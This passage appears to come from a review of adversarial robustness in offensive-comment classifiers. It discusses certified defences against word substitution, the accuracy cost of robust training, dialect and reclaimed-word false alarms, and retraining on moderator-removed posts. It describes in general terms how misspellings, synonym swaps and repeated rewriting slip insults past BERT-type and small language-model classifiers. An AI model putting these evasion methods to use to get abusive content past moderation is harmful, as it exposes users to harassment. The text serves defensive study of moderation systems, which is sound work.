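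For a 20-word comment with three visible words, Δ is 0.15 for one replaced word, 0.28 for two and 0.40 for three. A comment that the classifier flags in 80% of choices is therefore safe against any two replacements. For four replacements, Δ exceeds 0.5, so no certificate is possible. The operator estimates p from a sample and uses the lower end of its confidence interval.

Chai and colleagues object that random methods treat all words alike, while attackers pick the most influential ones. The proof still holds against such attackers, because Δ is the same whichever r words they choose. But the objection helps explain why the certificates cover so few changes.

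The method is especially weak when a comment contains one insult among harmless words. Suppose the classifier flags the comment only when its input includes "muppet". Then p is k/n, and so is Δ for one replaced word. Their difference is 0, so no choice of k gives a certificate. A certificate would be wrong here, because the allowed replacements for "muppet" include "genius", and the comment should pass after that change.

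SAFER, one of the defences Chai and colleagues compare, avoids this by allowing only listed synonyms. Its guarantee therefore covers only the substitutions on the list. If the list pairs "muppet" with "fool" but not with "mupp3t" or "baboon", the guarantee doesn't cover the last two. The masking proof covers any misspelling of a replaced word, but not an added space or friendly word, because these change the number of words. Chai and colleagues also list a newer method that handles insertions, deletions and reordering.

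Free rewriting is much harder to cover with a certificate. "You are boring" and "You inspire me to fall asleep" share only the word "you". Any set defined by counting edits that included both would also include a great many harmless sentences, and a certificate would require the classifier to give all of them the same verdict. A useful proof would need a set containing every sentence with the same meaning and no others, which nobody can specify.

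### What robust training costs

The loss of 2.5 points on unaltered cyberbullying texts is one of the few direct measurements of how much robust training worsens performance on unaltered text. ContiGuard's reported drop of 3.0% under alteration implies an accuracy of about 89% on unaltered text, compared with about 87% for Perspective. This shows no obvious harm from robust training, but a BERT trained only on the unaltered versions would be a fairer comparison. The main results for ARHOCD do not include a separate accuracy for unaltered text.

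None of the three studies measured false alarms on dialect or on reclaimed words, which are former slurs that members of a group use for themselves. If only the offensive training texts contain odd spelling, the classifier can learn to treat odd spelling itself as offensive. DynEscape avoids this by altering harmless texts in the same ways. But randomly swapped letters in standard English are a poor substitute for Scots or African American English, whose spellings follow their own patterns.

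Adversarial training can make a classifier worse at handling reclaimed words. It trains the classifier to give the same label when a few words change, but a few words often determine which label is correct. "You muppets" may be an insult where "us muppets" is a joke. If the allowed alterations include swapping pronouns, the classifier learns to ignore this difference. An operator can reduce the problem by including such pairs in the training data with different labels.

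Repeated retraining can take little computing time. With a fifth of the training data, ContiGuard took about nine minutes to learn each kind of alteration. Preparing the examples takes longer, because someone has to notice a new kind of alteration, then collect and label several hundred texts before training can start. Every retraining also shifts the scores, so the operator has to recheck the threshold and the false alarm rate.

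### Retraining on posts that moderators removed

Rusert and colleagues propose retraining classifiers on posts that the classifiers missed but moderators removed. A platform that stores its moderation decisions already has these posts, which contain alterations people actually use. Training on them targets the classifier's errors and doesn't require anyone to list possible alterations in advance.

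The main weakness is that not every removed post is offensive. Moderators also remove spam, off-topic remarks and posts whose meaning depends on the conversation, just as people delete tweets for reasons other than abuse. If 30% of 10,000 removed posts broke some other rule, labelling them all offensive would mislabel 3,000. A platform that records the reason for each removal can filter out many of these. It should also set aside posts that are offensive only in context, because a classifier that receives only the text would mostly learn from them to flag harmless wording.

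The posts are also a biased sample. Moderators mostly see what users report, so the sample may never include a disguise that only a small group understands. Every example is a missed offence, so training on these posts alone would push the classifier towards flagging more. The platform would need to add harmless posts with similar wording, such as those it restored after an appeal.

Results on Chinese posts are another reason not to expect too much from training. In tests by Jian and colleagues, fine-tuning small language models on platform posts hardly changed how often repeated rewriting succeeded. Those models differ from BERT-type classifiers, and the posts included spam and fraud, but the attack switched to wording that the training had not covered.

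Retraining on missed posts therefore seems better suited to catching disguises that have already spread than to stopping a determined attacker. A platform could test this by training one copy of its classifier on removed posts that the old version had missed and another on an equal number that it had caught. It could then compare the two copies' recall on the following month's posts at the same false alarm rate, and have people try to get new insults past both.
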